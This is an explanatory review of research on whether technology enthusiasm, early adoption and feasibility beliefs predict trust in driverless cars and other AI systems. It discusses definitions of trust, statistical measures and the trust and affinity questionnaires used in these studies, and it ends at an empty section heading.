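# Technology Enthusiasm, Early Adoption and Feasibility Beliefs as Predictors of Trust in New AI Systems

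## What this research asks and the terms it uses

Researchers on trust in automation study how people come to trust machines that act for them, such as autopilots, chatbots and self-driving cars, and how that trust affects people's behavior. Some test whether people's existing traits and beliefs predict how far they will trust a new system they have not yet used. Three such predictors are affinity for technology, readiness to adopt it early, and the belief that it is feasible. Much of the evidence comes from surveys about self-driving cars.

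Suppose two travellers land at San Antonio airport, and a friend offers each of them the same ride into town in a driverless car. Neither has been in one before. One gets in eagerly, while the other would rather queue for a taxi with a driver. What could we have known about them a week earlier that would have predicted this difference?

Many people now have this choice. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was running its driverless service in 14 cities by September 2026, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. In October, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could hail a ride. But even where the cars operate, few people use them. When the University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May 2026, only 5% had recently used a driverless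 ride service, and most doubted that the cars were safe (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026). Britons were the most wary in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Because so few people have ridden in a driverless car, most of the opinions in such surveys are not based on experience.

### Trust, willingness to use and reliance

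The usual definition of trust comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). It is the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. A passenger who falls asleep in a driverless car on the motorway is in that situation. Filling in a questionnaire doesn't involve that danger, so a survey of non-users can only record how much they expect they would trust the car.

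An older definition comes from research on people at work. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, even if one cannot monitor or control that party. They separated this willingness to take a risk from the act of taking it. They also distinguished trust from predictability, because people don't trust a boss with bad news if the boss predictably punishes whoever delivers it.

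Lee and See organized the competing definitions of trust using a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, a passenger believes that a self-driving car brakes for pedestrians, and partly for that reason she trusts it, which is an attitude. Her trust inclines her to plan on booking one, and that stated intention is her willingness to use. Reliance is a behaviour, and means acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it, as she does when she reads her phone while the car drives.

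Any step in this chain can fail to lead to the next. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it, but don't have time to switch it on. Conversely, Mayer and colleagues note that an employee may cooperate with a coworker they distrust because a manager would punish any betrayal, or because there is no alternative. A traveller who has missed the last train may likewise take a driverless car they distrust because they have no other way to travel. *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, connects the two definitions by treating the intention as the result of weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. A person could then agree to ride around a car park but refuse to ride on the motorway, with the same level of trust in the car.

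Trust in an AI system and willingness to use it are related, but the connection can be loose. In a survey of 97 employees of a Swiss bank, reported in *Trust in AI Revisited* (Karg, Jäger and Asprion, 2026), trust in ChatGPT accounted for 15.7% of the variation in intention to use it. A study that measures only willingness to use a system therefore hasn't measured trust in it.

High trust can also be misplaced. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is, and Lee and See describe failures caused by both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. A trait that predicts high trust might therefore predict either well-placed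 confidence or excessive trust, and researchers cannot tell which from a survey of attitudes alone.

### Trust before and after experience

In 2015 Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir divided trust in automation into three layers, which *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) explains for driving. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. It exists before any contact with a particular system and varies with age, gender, culture and personality. Situational trust is specific to a particular moment, such as overtaking a lorry in the rain. Learned trust comes from what a person has found out about the system, mostly by using it.

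Walker and colleagues think the scheme needs revision, because researchers draw the line between situational and learned trust in different places and sometimes use the terms interchangeably. They also point out that people start learning before their first ride, from news reports and other people's stories, and they call the resulting trust initial learned trust. The wary traveller in San Antonio may have a suspicious disposition, or may have read about a crash.

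Dispositional trust is also called propensity to trust automated technology. Theorists expect it to matter most at the start, because a person with no information about a particular system has to rely on expectations about systems in general. Mayer and colleagues proposed this for trust between people. Lee and See applied the idea to machines and added that the predisposition matters less as the relationship continues.

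Experience can quickly become the main basis for trust in a new system. In an on-road study that Walker and colleagues describe, fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, read the manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. By then each driver had seen the system handle a range of bends, speeds and weather, and had much less need to rely on a general attitude to automation.

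There is less direct evidence that disposition predicts trust more strongly among newcomers. Karg and colleagues repeated at the bank a study first run on students. Among the students, how well they thought ChatGPT performed was the strongest predictor of trust, with a coefficient of 0.377 against 0.258 for propensity to trust. (The coefficient is the number of standard deviations by which trust rises when the predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed; a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of scores from the average.) At the bank, where staff did not use ChatGPT for their work, propensity was the stronger of the two, at 0.340 against 0.224 for performance. Karg and colleagues suggest that the bank employees were at an earlier stage of forming trust. That fits the theory, but the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval for performance at the bank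 runs from about −0.03 to 0.48, which includes the students' figure, so the two groups may not differ.

Disposition still matters once people have experience with a system. In the same survey, employees with a higher propensity to trust also rated ChatGPT's performance much higher, which suggests that disposition affects how people judge the evidence. Being disposed to trust does not make people gullible. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for low scorers.

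### The three predictors

Affinity for technology is the tendency to seek out and enjoy close engagement with technical systems. It differs from early adoption: a hobbyist who takes gadgets apart and can explain what every chip does may keep an eight-year-old phone because it still works. Her affinity could raise or lower her trust in a driverless car, since she knows more than most people about both how machines work and how they fail. Kaufman, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *Predicting Trust In Autonomous Vehicles* that earlier studies tend to find higher trust among people with higher affinity.

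Early adoption means taking up new technology sooner than most people, and as a trait it is the readiness to do so. An example is a man who owns every new phone, watch and speaker within a week of its release and has never wondered how any of them works. He may like novelty or like being seen with it. Questionnaires do not always distinguish him from the hobbyist. Kaufman and colleagues measured affinity with four questions, and the sample question they print is about being quick to bring new technologies into one's life, which describes him far better than the hobbyist.

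Feasibility belief is the belief that a technology, with the infrastructure it needs, can work in practice. A retired neighbour with no interest in gadgets, who has watched driverless cars pass her window for a year, may be sure that they work but still not want to ride in one. Many Londoners seem to be in a similar position. In YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, most felt uncomfortable about the cars but tended to believe that they would one day be as safe as cars with human drivers. That is a belief about future safety, which is closely related to feasibility belief but not the same. Feasibility belief also differs from a risk-benefit judgement, which is a person's estimate of the harms and gains of using a particular system. The neighbour could accept that the cars work and still decide that the gain is too small to bother with.

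Technology enthusiasm and early adoption extend across all sorts of devices and look like dispositions in Hoff and Bashir's sense. A feasibility belief is about one technology, and a month of bad news could change it. This difference affects any comparison of the three as predictors of trust. *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (2024), which introduces a questionnaire for that propensity, assumes that specific traits predict specific outcomes better than general ones do. A belief about whether driverless cars are feasible concerns the same technology as trust in driverless cars, so it has an advantage over the other two in predicting that trust.

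This research draws on three traditions. The first, diffusion of innovations, was made famous by the sociologist Everett Rogers. It deals with how new things spread through a population and who takes them up when, and the term "early adoption" comes from it. The second, research on technology acceptance, began with new software at work and explains people's intention to use a technology by how useful and how easy to use they think it is. Kaufman and colleagues took their feasibility question from a questionnaire in this tradition, the Autonomous Vehicle Acceptance Model. The third, research on trust in automation, began with cockpits, ships and control rooms, where the worry was that operators would rely on a machine too much or too little. The traditions have borrowed from one another. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, suggest that theories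 of technology acceptance led automation researchers to describe trust as an attitude, while researchers of human relationships describe it as a willingness. But their outcomes differ across the three traditions, so a reader has to check whether a finding such as "early adopters are more positive about driverless cars" is about purchases, intentions or trust.

### Reading the statistics

The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line relationship. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. Lee and See report a correlation of 0.56 between people's scores on a well-known test of trust in others, taken twice, seven months apart. People's rank order partly held over that time but also changed considerably.

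Squaring r gives the share of variance explained. In the Swiss bank survey, the coefficient linking trust to intention to use ChatGPT was 0.397. With only one predictor, this coefficient equals r, so trust explained about 15.7% of the variance in intention. This means that if one guessed that every employee had the average intention and added up the squared errors, adjusting each guess for the employee's trust would reduce the total by about 15.7%. The confidence interval for the coefficient runs from 0.233 to 0.561, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 31%.

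When predictors overlap, the shares of variance they each explain can't simply be added together. Propensity to trust and three beliefs about ChatGPT together explained 47.9% of the variance in trust at the bank, but some of that variance could be explained by more than one of the four measures. A measure's incremental validity is the additional variance it explains once the others are already in the model.

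Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 1,457 young adults, most of them at one American university, and split them into high and low trust in autonomous vehicles. On a five-point scale of feasibility belief, the high-trust group averaged 3.43 and the low-trust group 2.58. Dividing the difference of 0.85 by the standard deviation, which is a little under 1, gives a d of 0.88. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random member of the high-trust group would outscore one from the low-trust group about 73% of the time.

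Kaufman and colleagues label this effect large by a common convention, while Karg and colleagues use a different convention to label their 0.397 medium. It is safer to compare the numbers than the labels. For two groups of nearly equal size, a d of 0.88 corresponds to an r of about 0.40, so the two results are practically the same size. The match is rough because splitting people into high and low groups discards information and usually weakens a correlation.

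None of these figures shows that one thing causes another. In statistics, a predictor is anything that improves a guess about the outcome, even if both were measured in the same questionnaire. People who think driverless cars are feasible may trust them for that reason, or they may have trusted the cars first, perhaps because of a friend's account, and then concluded that the technology must work. The answers to both questions may also reflect a single favourable feeling. Kaufman and colleagues argue that age, for example, often predicts trust in AI only because it is associated with technical expertise, familiarity and openness to new things. A company can still use age to choose whom to invite for a trial ride, but a city that hopes to raise trust by persuading residents that the cars are feasible needs to know that this belief causes trust.

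## Choosing a measure of trust to predict

A researcher who wants to know whether technology enthusiasts trust driverless cars has to decide what counts as trust. She could ask people whether they tend to trust machines, whether they trust Waymo's cars, or whether they would let one drive them home in heavy rain. The same person can answer these questions differently, and a trait that predicts one answer well may predict another badly.

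David Scholz, Johannes Kraus and Linda Miller distinguish the propensity to trust from perceived trustworthiness and reliance intention in *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology*. Perceived trustworthiness is an attitude to a particular system, close to what Lee and See call trust. Reliance intention is the willingness to depend on the system on a given occasion when something could go wrong.

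Propensity is the easiest to measure, since respondents don't need to know anything about the system. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) treats it as a baseline for the interactions that follow. But propensity is a poor outcome for a study of a new system. Affinity and propensity both concern technology in general, so a correlation between them doesn't show who will trust a driverless car. A study of that question should normally use the attitude to the car as the outcome and include propensity among the predictors. A reliance intention suits a narrower practical question, such as which customers would accept a driverless ride to the airport.

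### How the outcome changes the predictors

The strength of a predictor can depend heavily on the system that respondents have in mind. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, asked 270 Americans how readily they trust machines. Each then read a short story about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant that picks phone plans, or an app that diagnoses illness. The system did its job well in half the stories and failed in the rest. The assistant's failure, for example, left the reader with poor reception and too little data for six months.

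Propensity to trust machines correlated with trust in a self-driving car at 0.67 among people who read about a good car and at 0.15 among those who read about a bad one. It therefore accounted for 45% of the variance in trust in the first group and 2% in the second. The groups had only 44 and 46 members, but chance alone is unlikely to produce so wide a gap. Part of the reason is that trust scores for the bad car bunched together at the low end, which left less variation for any trait to predict.

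The medical app produced the same pattern (0.53 and −0.09), but the pattern doesn't always hold. In a second study of 270 more people, McGrath and colleagues varied the system's integrity, meaning roughly whether it treated users fairly. Propensity predicted trust in an airline booking app about equally well whether the app was fair (0.46) or not (0.45). Still, propensity may look more important in a survey that introduces driverless cars with a favorable description than in one that opens with a crash.

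The results change again when the outcome is the intention to use a system. In the second study, propensity was modestly linked to intention to use each system, with coefficients from 0.23 to 0.27. When McGrath and colleagues added trust in the system to the model, those coefficients fell to between −0.06 and 0.01. A researcher who predicts intention and includes trust among the predictors could conclude that propensity doesn't matter, even though it predicts trust itself.

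### The Trust in Automation Scale

McGrath and colleagues measured trust with the most widely used questionnaire in the field, the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Respondents rate 12 statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable", and five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive". Researchers usually reverse the scores on the negative ones and average all 12.

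The scale is popular, but the early evidence for it was weak. Experts who reviewed it for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of human-robot interaction questionnaires at George Mason University, noted that Jian and colleagues had tested words rather than statements. The team did not report how they turned the words into statements, and it is unclear whether they tested the statements. They also reported no test of the scale's validity, meaning whether it measures trust.

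Later researchers have filled much of that gap. In both of McGrath and colleagues' studies, people gave the better system clearly higher scores (d = 1.5 to 2.5), whichever AI application they had read about. The scores also predicted intentions to use the system. So the scale is sensitive to differences in trust in current AI as well as in the industrial automation of 2000.

Researchers disagree about whether the 12-statement questionnaire yields one score or two. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) showed 1,485 people videos of a chatbot and an automated car. In one version the car drove safely through a city; in another it approached a crossing and seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. A single score fitted the answers badly, reaching 0.157 on a common index of misfit where researchers look for values below 0.06. Separate scores for trust and distrust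 reduced this to 0.103, which is still too high, although the two-score version passed on two other indices. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise averaging the seven positive statements as trust and the five negative ones as distrust.

Whether distrust is a separate attitude is harder to settle. All the distrust statements are negative and all the trust statements positive, so a habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content could by itself separate the answers into two dimensions. Scharowski and colleagues point out that positive emotions while watching had a moderate positive correlation with trust but only a weak negative one with distrust. This would be odd if trust and distrust were simple opposites, but a habit of agreeing would produce the same pattern. Scholz and colleagues cite evidence against a separate distrust dimension, at least for propensity. Researchers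 can report both scores with no extra effort, and doing so would reveal a predictor that reduces suspicion without creating confidence.

The statement "I am familiar with the system" needs particular care in research on early adopters. It fits poorly with the others, correlating at only 0.33 to 0.39 with the total in McGrath and colleagues' data, where "I can trust the system" reached 0.84 or more. People who take up new technology early are more likely to know any given system, so a study that includes the statement will count some of their familiarity as trust. It is worth running the analysis both with and without it.

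Researchers also adapt existing trust questionnaires to their topic, for instance by changing "the system" to "the artificial intelligence". Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires modified in some way. People react differently to different names for the same technology, so researchers need to check a reworded scale again, but few do.

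### Körber's questionnaire and the Human-AI Trust Scale

Moritz Körber's questionnaire, also called Trust in Automation, has 19 statements in six groups. Only two directly measure trust in the system, including "I trust the system". The others cover the system's competence, how well the respondent understands it, whether she knows similar systems, what she thinks of its developers, and whether she tends to trust automation in general. Covering all of these is useful if the researcher scores the groups separately. If she averages all 19 statements, the outcome will include familiarity and the general tendency to trust automation, which she may want to use as predictors.

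The database's entry *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) rates the questionnaire at 62%. Körber defines trust much as Mayer and colleagues did, as a willingness to be vulnerable, but the reviewers judged that the final statements don't capture that definition. They also marked the questionnaire down because Körber tested the initial set of statements with fewer than ten respondents per statement.

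Both questionnaires treat the machine as a tool. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, argue that people who talk with a chatbot every day also judge it as a kind of partner. They combined statements from existing scales on trust in machines and trust in people with a few from interviews. Two large surveys in China and the United States, of 1,546 and 1,426 people, reduced these to the 22 statements of the Human-AI Trust Scale, which has four dimensions:

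- Affective trust: "AI is my close friend".
- Competence trust: "The AI is reliable".
- Benevolence and integrity: "I could talk freely to AI and know that AI would want to listen".
- Perceived risk: "The AI is deceptive".

Four of the five perceived-risk statements are Jian's distrust statements with "the AI" in place of "the system", so what Scharowski and colleagues call distrust is labelled risk here. If a researcher used perceived risk to predict a total score on this scale, the predictor and the outcome would partly measure the same thing.

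Scores on the scale correlate at 0.40 with technology readiness, a measure that combines optimism and innovativeness with discomfort and insecurity about technology. This correlation may overstate how much technology enthusiasts trust AI, because some of the statements, such as "I like using AI for chatting to relax", are about enjoyment, and enthusiasts are likely to agree with them whether or not they trust the answers. Sun and colleagues also excluded people who had never used generative AI from the second survey. Their scale may suit regular users of ChatGPT, but it is of little use for studying people who are using a system for the first time.

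Some researchers would drop statements about a machine's goodwill. *Mortal vs. Machine*, which proposes a scale for comparing trust in people and robots, leaves benevolence out on the grounds that current robots can't have genuine goodwill and that such questions make many respondents drop out. Scholz and colleagues kept such statements, although about 35% of those on benevolence and integrity seemed unanswerable for a machine when they asked people directly. People's answers to these followed much the same pattern as their answers to the rest, and an analysis that used only widely answerable statements led to the same conclusions. Dropping statements about goodwill would probably lose little in a study of driverless cars, but it would lose more in a study of AI companions.

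### One question or several

Many researchers just ask people how much they trust the system instead of using any of these questionnaires. A 2021 review by Kohn and colleagues, cited by McGrath and colleagues, found that researchers most often used measures they had created themselves, many of which were a single question.

Answers to a single question are prone to random error. A respondent may misread the question, be in a bad mood, or hesitate between 4 and 5. Such errors tend to cancel out over several questions. Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, give this as a reason for limiting their review to studies with longer scales, and add that several questions can cover more aspects of a complex idea.

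Averaging several questions makes a trust score more reliable, and most of the benefit comes from the first few. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't random error. If *k* questions correlate with one another at *r* on average, the reliability of their average is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). In McGrath and colleagues' data, the statements in Jian's scale correlate at around 0.55, so one statement has a reliability of 0.55, three have 0.79, and twelve have 0.94. Random error multiplies a correlation by the square root of the reliability. If the true correlation between affinity and trust were 0.50, and the researcher measured affinity perfectly, she would see about 0.37 with one trust question, 0.44 with three and 0.48 with twelve.

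McGrath and colleagues therefore built a three-statement version, which covers only whether people feel confident in the system, find it reliable and think they can trust it. It separated good from bad performance even more sharply than the full scale (d = 2.1 against 1.6), but its correlation with propensity to trust machines was weaker (0.31 against 0.58). A different group of 91 people filled in each version, so some of that difference may be due to chance. But the short version also has no statement about integrity, and it may respond more to what the system has just done and less to what the person was like beforehand. That makes it useful for asking passengers every ten minutes during a ride, but less suitable for a survey about predictors.

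Answers to a single question are also hard to compare across studies, because each team words its own question. Scharowski and colleagues generally advise against single-question measures, though one was adequate for their own check that viewers found the car videos riskier than the chatbot ones.

### Propensity as a rival to affinity

Scholz and colleagues tested propensity and affinity against the same outcomes. They recruited a British online panel in 2021 and spread the questions over three sessions so that people wouldn't get tired or bored. After removing participants who failed attention checks, rushed, or gave the same answer throughout, they had 669 left, with an average age of about 51.

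In the first session, people answered questions about their personality, including nine on affinity for technology. In the second, they rated matching statements about people and about automated systems, such as "Automated technological systems are very capable". Scholz and colleagues used these statements to build two 14-statement scales that measure propensity to trust humans and propensity to trust automated technology. In the full set of statements, the two propensities correlated at 0.45 after correction for measurement error. People who trust other people tend to trust automated technology too, but many trust one and not the other.

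In the third session, everyone watched videos, each under a minute long, in which two robots introduced themselves and showed how they move. TIAGo looks roughly human, and Lio looks more like an animal. People rated each robot on Jian's 12 statements and said whether they would use it. They also played an imaginary trust game, once with a stranger and once with an unfamiliar robot. The player has £10 and can send any part of it to the partner. The amount sent triples, and the partner then decides how much to send back. Sending a lot can earn the player much more, but the partner may keep everything.

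As expected, propensity to trust automated technology predicted trust in the robots, and the intention to use them, better than propensity to trust humans did. That advantage disappeared in the game, where each propensity predicted how much money people sent, but neither predicted it better for its own kind of partner. Scholz and colleagues suspect that the imagined game was too unrealistic to show the difference. Alternatively, the advantage on the ratings may have come partly from similar wording, since the propensity scale and Jian's scale both contain statements about competence and integrity, while the game measured only the amount of money sent.

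People with higher affinity for technology also had a higher propensity to trust automated technology, while affinity was unrelated to propensity to trust humans. Because of this overlap, a study that measures only affinity may attribute the effects of propensity to it. Propensity explained 1% to 8% of the variance beyond what affinity explained, depending on the outcome. The upper figure was 10% when Scholz and colleagues compared propensity with six broad personality traits, and 17% when they compared it with propensity to trust humans. Affinity seems to capture more of what propensity predicts than those other traits do, but not all of it.

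The 1% to 8% that propensity adds to affinity doesn't show which is the better predictor, because what affinity adds to propensity depends on how strongly the two correlate. Suppose that affinity correlates with trust at 0.30 and propensity at 0.40. If they correlate with each other at 0.2, affinity explains about 5% of the variance in trust beyond what propensity explains, and propensity explains 12% beyond what affinity explains. If they correlate at 0.6, affinity adds about half a percent and propensity nearly 8%. A study that proposes affinity as a predictor of trust should therefore measure propensity too and report what each adds to the other.

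### When the outcome is not trust

To develop their scale, Scholz and colleagues collected 609 statements from 52 published trust questionnaires. They could match only 315 to part of their definition of propensity to trust, and they concluded that many of the 609 did not measure trust at all. Some, for example, were about enjoying the system. Definitions of trust can also be unclear or missing. Aquilino and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of trust in AI and found that 13 had no clear definition of trust, while one included the intention to keep using an algorithm in its definition.

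Such mixtures can make a predictor look related to trust when it is related only to something else in the scale. Suppose a "trust" scale has two equally weighted questions, one asking whether people would feel safe in a driverless car and the other whether driverless cars are a good idea. A town planner might feel safe in one but think it a bad idea to fill the streets with them, while an enthusiast might love the idea but feel uneasy as a passenger. If enthusiasm is unrelated to feeling safe but correlates at 0.50 with thinking the cars a good idea, and the two questions correlate with each other at 0.50, then enthusiasm will correlate with the "trust" score at about 0.29, even though enthusiasts feel no safer than other people.

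Measuring willingness to use a system causes a similar problem, especially when early adoption is the predictor. Someone who likes to try things first may accept a driverless ride because it is new, while someone who enjoys driving may decline even if they think the car is competent. Being an early adopter nearly means being willing to try new technology, so a link between early adoption and willingness to ride isn't evidence that early adopters trust the car. When a source cites the link that way, it helps to check what the original respondents rated.

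Using intention as a stand-in for trust can be defended because the two sometimes correlate very closely. In McGrath and colleagues' first two studies, agreement with "I can trust the system" correlated with intention to use it at 0.81 to 0.92. But their participants were judging a system in a story, where price, habit and the pleasure of driving hardly mattered, and the good and bad versions pushed trust and intention in the same direction. A survey about real driverless cars is more like the study at the Swiss bank, where employees had real jobs and real alternatives and the correlation was only about 0.40.

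It is safer to measure each outcome separately. *Psychological traits and appropriate reliance* describes an experiment in which 250 people classified items with advice from an AI. The outcomes included how much people trusted the advice and how much they relied on it, and the predictors included propensity to trust and affinity. This design can identify a trait that makes people rely on a system without trusting it.

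## Measuring affinity for technology and early adoption

Several well-known questionnaires mix curiosity about machines with a desire for new ones, and their names don't always match their contents. A hobbyist who takes gadgets apart but keeps an eight-year-old phone should score differently from someone who buys every new device within a week. If a questionnaire gives them the same score, a researcher who finds that high scorers trust driverless cars can't tell which trait is linked to that trust.

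### The Affinity for Technology Interaction scale

The Affinity for Technology Interaction (ATI) scale is a widely used questionnaire for affinity. In *A Personal Resource for Technology Interaction*, Franke, Attig and Wessel (2018) based its nine statements on need for cognition, a stable tendency to seek out and enjoy demanding thinking. A person with high affinity enjoys figuring out a new thermostat by working through all its menus, while someone with low affinity only sets the temperature.

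Lezhnina and Kismihók (2020), in *A multi-method psychometric assessment of the affinity for technology interaction (ATI) scale*, cite research that links need for cognition to processing information critically. This is one more reason affinity could lower trust as well as raise it.

In several studies with more than 1,500 participants in total, Franke and colleagues found that ATI scores correlated moderately to highly with need for cognition, enthusiasm for technology and "geekism", an intense interest in things like computers. People with high scores also reported using technical systems more, learning them more successfully and solving more technical problems. The scores correlated at most weakly with the Big Five personality traits, so a general personality test can't replace the scale.

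Lezhnina and Kismihók reached a similar conclusion when they reanalyzed the answers of 240 Americans from Franke and colleagues' data. They clustered the measures by how closely the scores were related. The ATI was in the same cluster as geekism and interest in technology, while the Big Five formed a separate one. The results support the ATI as a measure of engagement, but they do not show how closely it tracks early adoption, because none of these measures records when people took up a new device.

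### Scoring one respondent

People answer each statement from 1 ("completely disagree") to 6 ("completely agree"). Agreement indicates high affinity, except on statements 3, 6 and 8, where it indicates low affinity. The researcher therefore subtracts each of those three answers from 7 before averaging all nine scores.

Suppose the hobbyist, Rosa, repairs hospital scanners for a living. The table shows her answers to the statements, which are shortened from the English wording in Kim, Park and Jeong (2023), *Reliability and Validity Analysis of the Korean Version*.

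| Statement (shortened) | Rosa's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I like to go into technical systems in detail | 6 | 6 |
| 2. I like testing what new systems can do | 5 | 5 |
| 3. I mostly deal with technical systems because I must (reversed) | 5 | 2 |
| 4. I try out a new system intensively | 5 | 5 |
| 5. I enjoy spending time getting to know a new system | 5 | 5 |
| 6. If a system works, I don't care how or why (reversed) | 1 | 6 |
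| 7. I try to understand exactly how a system works | 6 | 6 |
| 8. Knowing the basic functions is enough for me (reversed) | 2 | 5 |
| 9. I try to use everything a system can do | 4 | 4 |

Rosa's nine scores add up to 44, for an average of 4.89. If the researcher had forgotten to reverse the three statements, Rosa's average would have been 4.33, and she would have looked much more ordinary.

Interpreting the score requires a comparison group. Franke and colleagues sampled 232 people who matched the population in age, gender and education. *Needs and Attitudes of Older Chronic Back Pain Patients towards a Wearable*, which used the same scale, reports that this sample averaged 3.61 with a standard deviation of 1.08. Rosa is about 1.2 standard deviations above that average, which would place her above roughly 88% of people if the scores followed a bell curve. The men averaged 4.13 and the women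 3.13, so she would be above about 96% of women. Because this gap is so large, a study of affinity and trust should also record gender. If men trust driverless cars more for a reason unrelated to affinity, affinity will still appear to predict trust.

Readers may need to convert scores from different studies before comparing them. Some researchers add up the nine scores, as in *Reliability and validity of the Turkish version of the digital competence questionnaire*, where totals can range from 9 to 54 and Rosa would get 44. Others change the number of answer options. *Inclusion of technology affinity in self scale* (Henrich, Kleespies and colleagues, 2022) offered five, as did Kaufman and colleagues' survey of young adults. An average of 4 is 75% of the way up a five-point scale but 60% of the way up a six-point one.

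The introduction to the scale also matters because it defines "technical systems" for respondents. Henrich and colleagues followed the original in defining them as apps, other software and entire digital devices, such as phones, televisions and car navigation. *A chatbot-based intervention with ELME to improve stress and health-related parameters*, a clinical trial protocol, also includes the chatbot being tested. A researcher who likewise told people to think of driverless cars would be measuring their interest in those cars, and would probably find a stronger link with trust for that reason alone.

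### Reversed statements and translations

Rosa scored lowest on statement 3. She agreed that she mostly deals with technical systems because she has to, since repairing them is her job. Without that statement, she would average 5.25. Statement 3 is a known weakness of the scale. In the American data that Lezhnina and Kismihók reanalyzed, it correlated with the other statements at only 0.14 to 0.26, while the rest correlated with one another at 0.46 to 0.85.

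One poor statement out of nine does little harm to the total score. Researchers usually estimate a scale's reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is based on the correlations between the scale's statements. In Franke and colleagues' samples, alpha ranged from 0.83 to 0.92. In the American data it was 0.90 with statement 3 and 0.92 without it. Lezhnina and Kismihók recommend testing the statement on a larger sample before dropping it.

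Translation has caused more trouble. Kim and colleagues gave a Korean version to 154 hospital nurses and found an alpha of 0.79. Statement 3 worked well, but statements 6 and 8 barely correlated with the rest (−0.08 to 0.19), though they correlated with each other at 0.50. Both begin with "It is enough for me", and Kim and colleagues think the Korean phrase suggests that one has already worked hard and needn't do more. A conscientious nurse who loves learning new equipment could therefore still agree with both statements.

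*Psychometric Properties and Validation of the Chinese Adaption* (2025), a study by BMW researchers, tested the Chinese translation on 102 people who had come to a driving simulator or a focus group in Beijing. All three reversed statements grouped separately from the others. The study offers two possible explanations. The reversed statements may measure passive interest in technology while the others measure active engagement with it, or people may answer reversed statements differently, for example because they misread them.

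The second explanation, that the wording caused the split, seems more likely. The split separates the reversed statements exactly from the ordinary ones, and it's hard to see why being content with a system's basic functions would show passive interest. Different reversed statements also cause problems in different countries, which suggests a fault in the wording rather than two kinds of affinity. A version with equal numbers of reversed and ordinary statements about both interest and engagement could settle the question, though a sample of 102 is small for such a test.

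Researchers have translated the scale into at least eleven languages, including Spanish, Finnish, Persian and Turkish. Studies of the Finnish and Persian versions supported using a single score. Anyone using a translation can check this in their own data by correlating the three reversed statements with the other six. If the correlations are close to zero, it is worth repeating the analysis with only the six ordinary statements. If the Korean team had studied trust, statements 6 and 8 would mostly have added noise to the affinity score and weakened its link with trust.

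### The TA-EG questionnaire

The older German questionnaire TA-EG, published by Katja Karrer and colleagues in 2009, covers much more than engagement. Its 19 statements fall into four groups: enthusiasm for technology, competence in using it, its good consequences and its bad consequences. According to *The Story* on the TAEG website, some statements later became dated because they referred to old ways of buying technology or reading about it.

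Karrer-Gauß, Roesler and Siebert (2024), in *Neuauflage des TAEG Fragebogens*, updated the questionnaire, reduced it to 12 statements and tested it on 1,206 people. They published German norms by gender, age and education so researchers can compare a respondent with similar people. Their team has since tested Japanese, Spanish and English versions on about 300 people each in Japan, Mexico and the United States. The old version remains in use, for example in *Technology affinity, digital tool use, and implications for health professions education* (2026).

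The English items in TAEG's *Affinity for Technology Questionnaire* (2024) vary in content. "I love having new electronic devices" describes the gadget buyer, and "I know a lot about electronic devices" describes Rosa. "Electronic devices make things safer" is a belief about what technology does to the world, so it describes neither of them.

That last kind of statement is a problem for research on trust. Someone who thinks devices make things safer has already expressed something close to trust in technology, so a correlation between the total score and trust in driverless cars would partly reflect this overlap. The ATI has no statements about whether technology is good, safe or useful, so its correlations with trust are easier to interpret.

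Combining the four groups of statements into one score also hides differences between people. Suppose that Rosa averages 2 for enthusiasm, 5 for competence, 3 for good consequences and 2 for bad ones (reverse-scored) on the five-point scale, while the gadget buyer averages 5, 2, 3 and 2. Both have a total score of 3, the average of the four numbers. Karrer-Gauß and colleagues introduced a total score in their revision, but a study of trust should keep the four groups separate. For a similar reason, Franke and colleagues compared the ATI only with the enthusiasm statements, which they considered the closest to affinity.

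Even the TA-EG's enthusiasm statements differ from the ATI's. In the English version, they are about loving new devices, trying them out, and getting excited when one comes on the market. Two of these three fit the gadget buyer better than Rosa. The enthusiasm score therefore partly measures the appetite for novelty that leads to early adoption.

The English introduction also creates a practical difficulty for research on cars. It counts car navigation as an electronic device but tells people not to think of vehicles or their engines. That is reasonable for measuring a general trait, but it leaves people to decide whether to treat a driverless car as an electronic device or a vehicle.

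### Short forms

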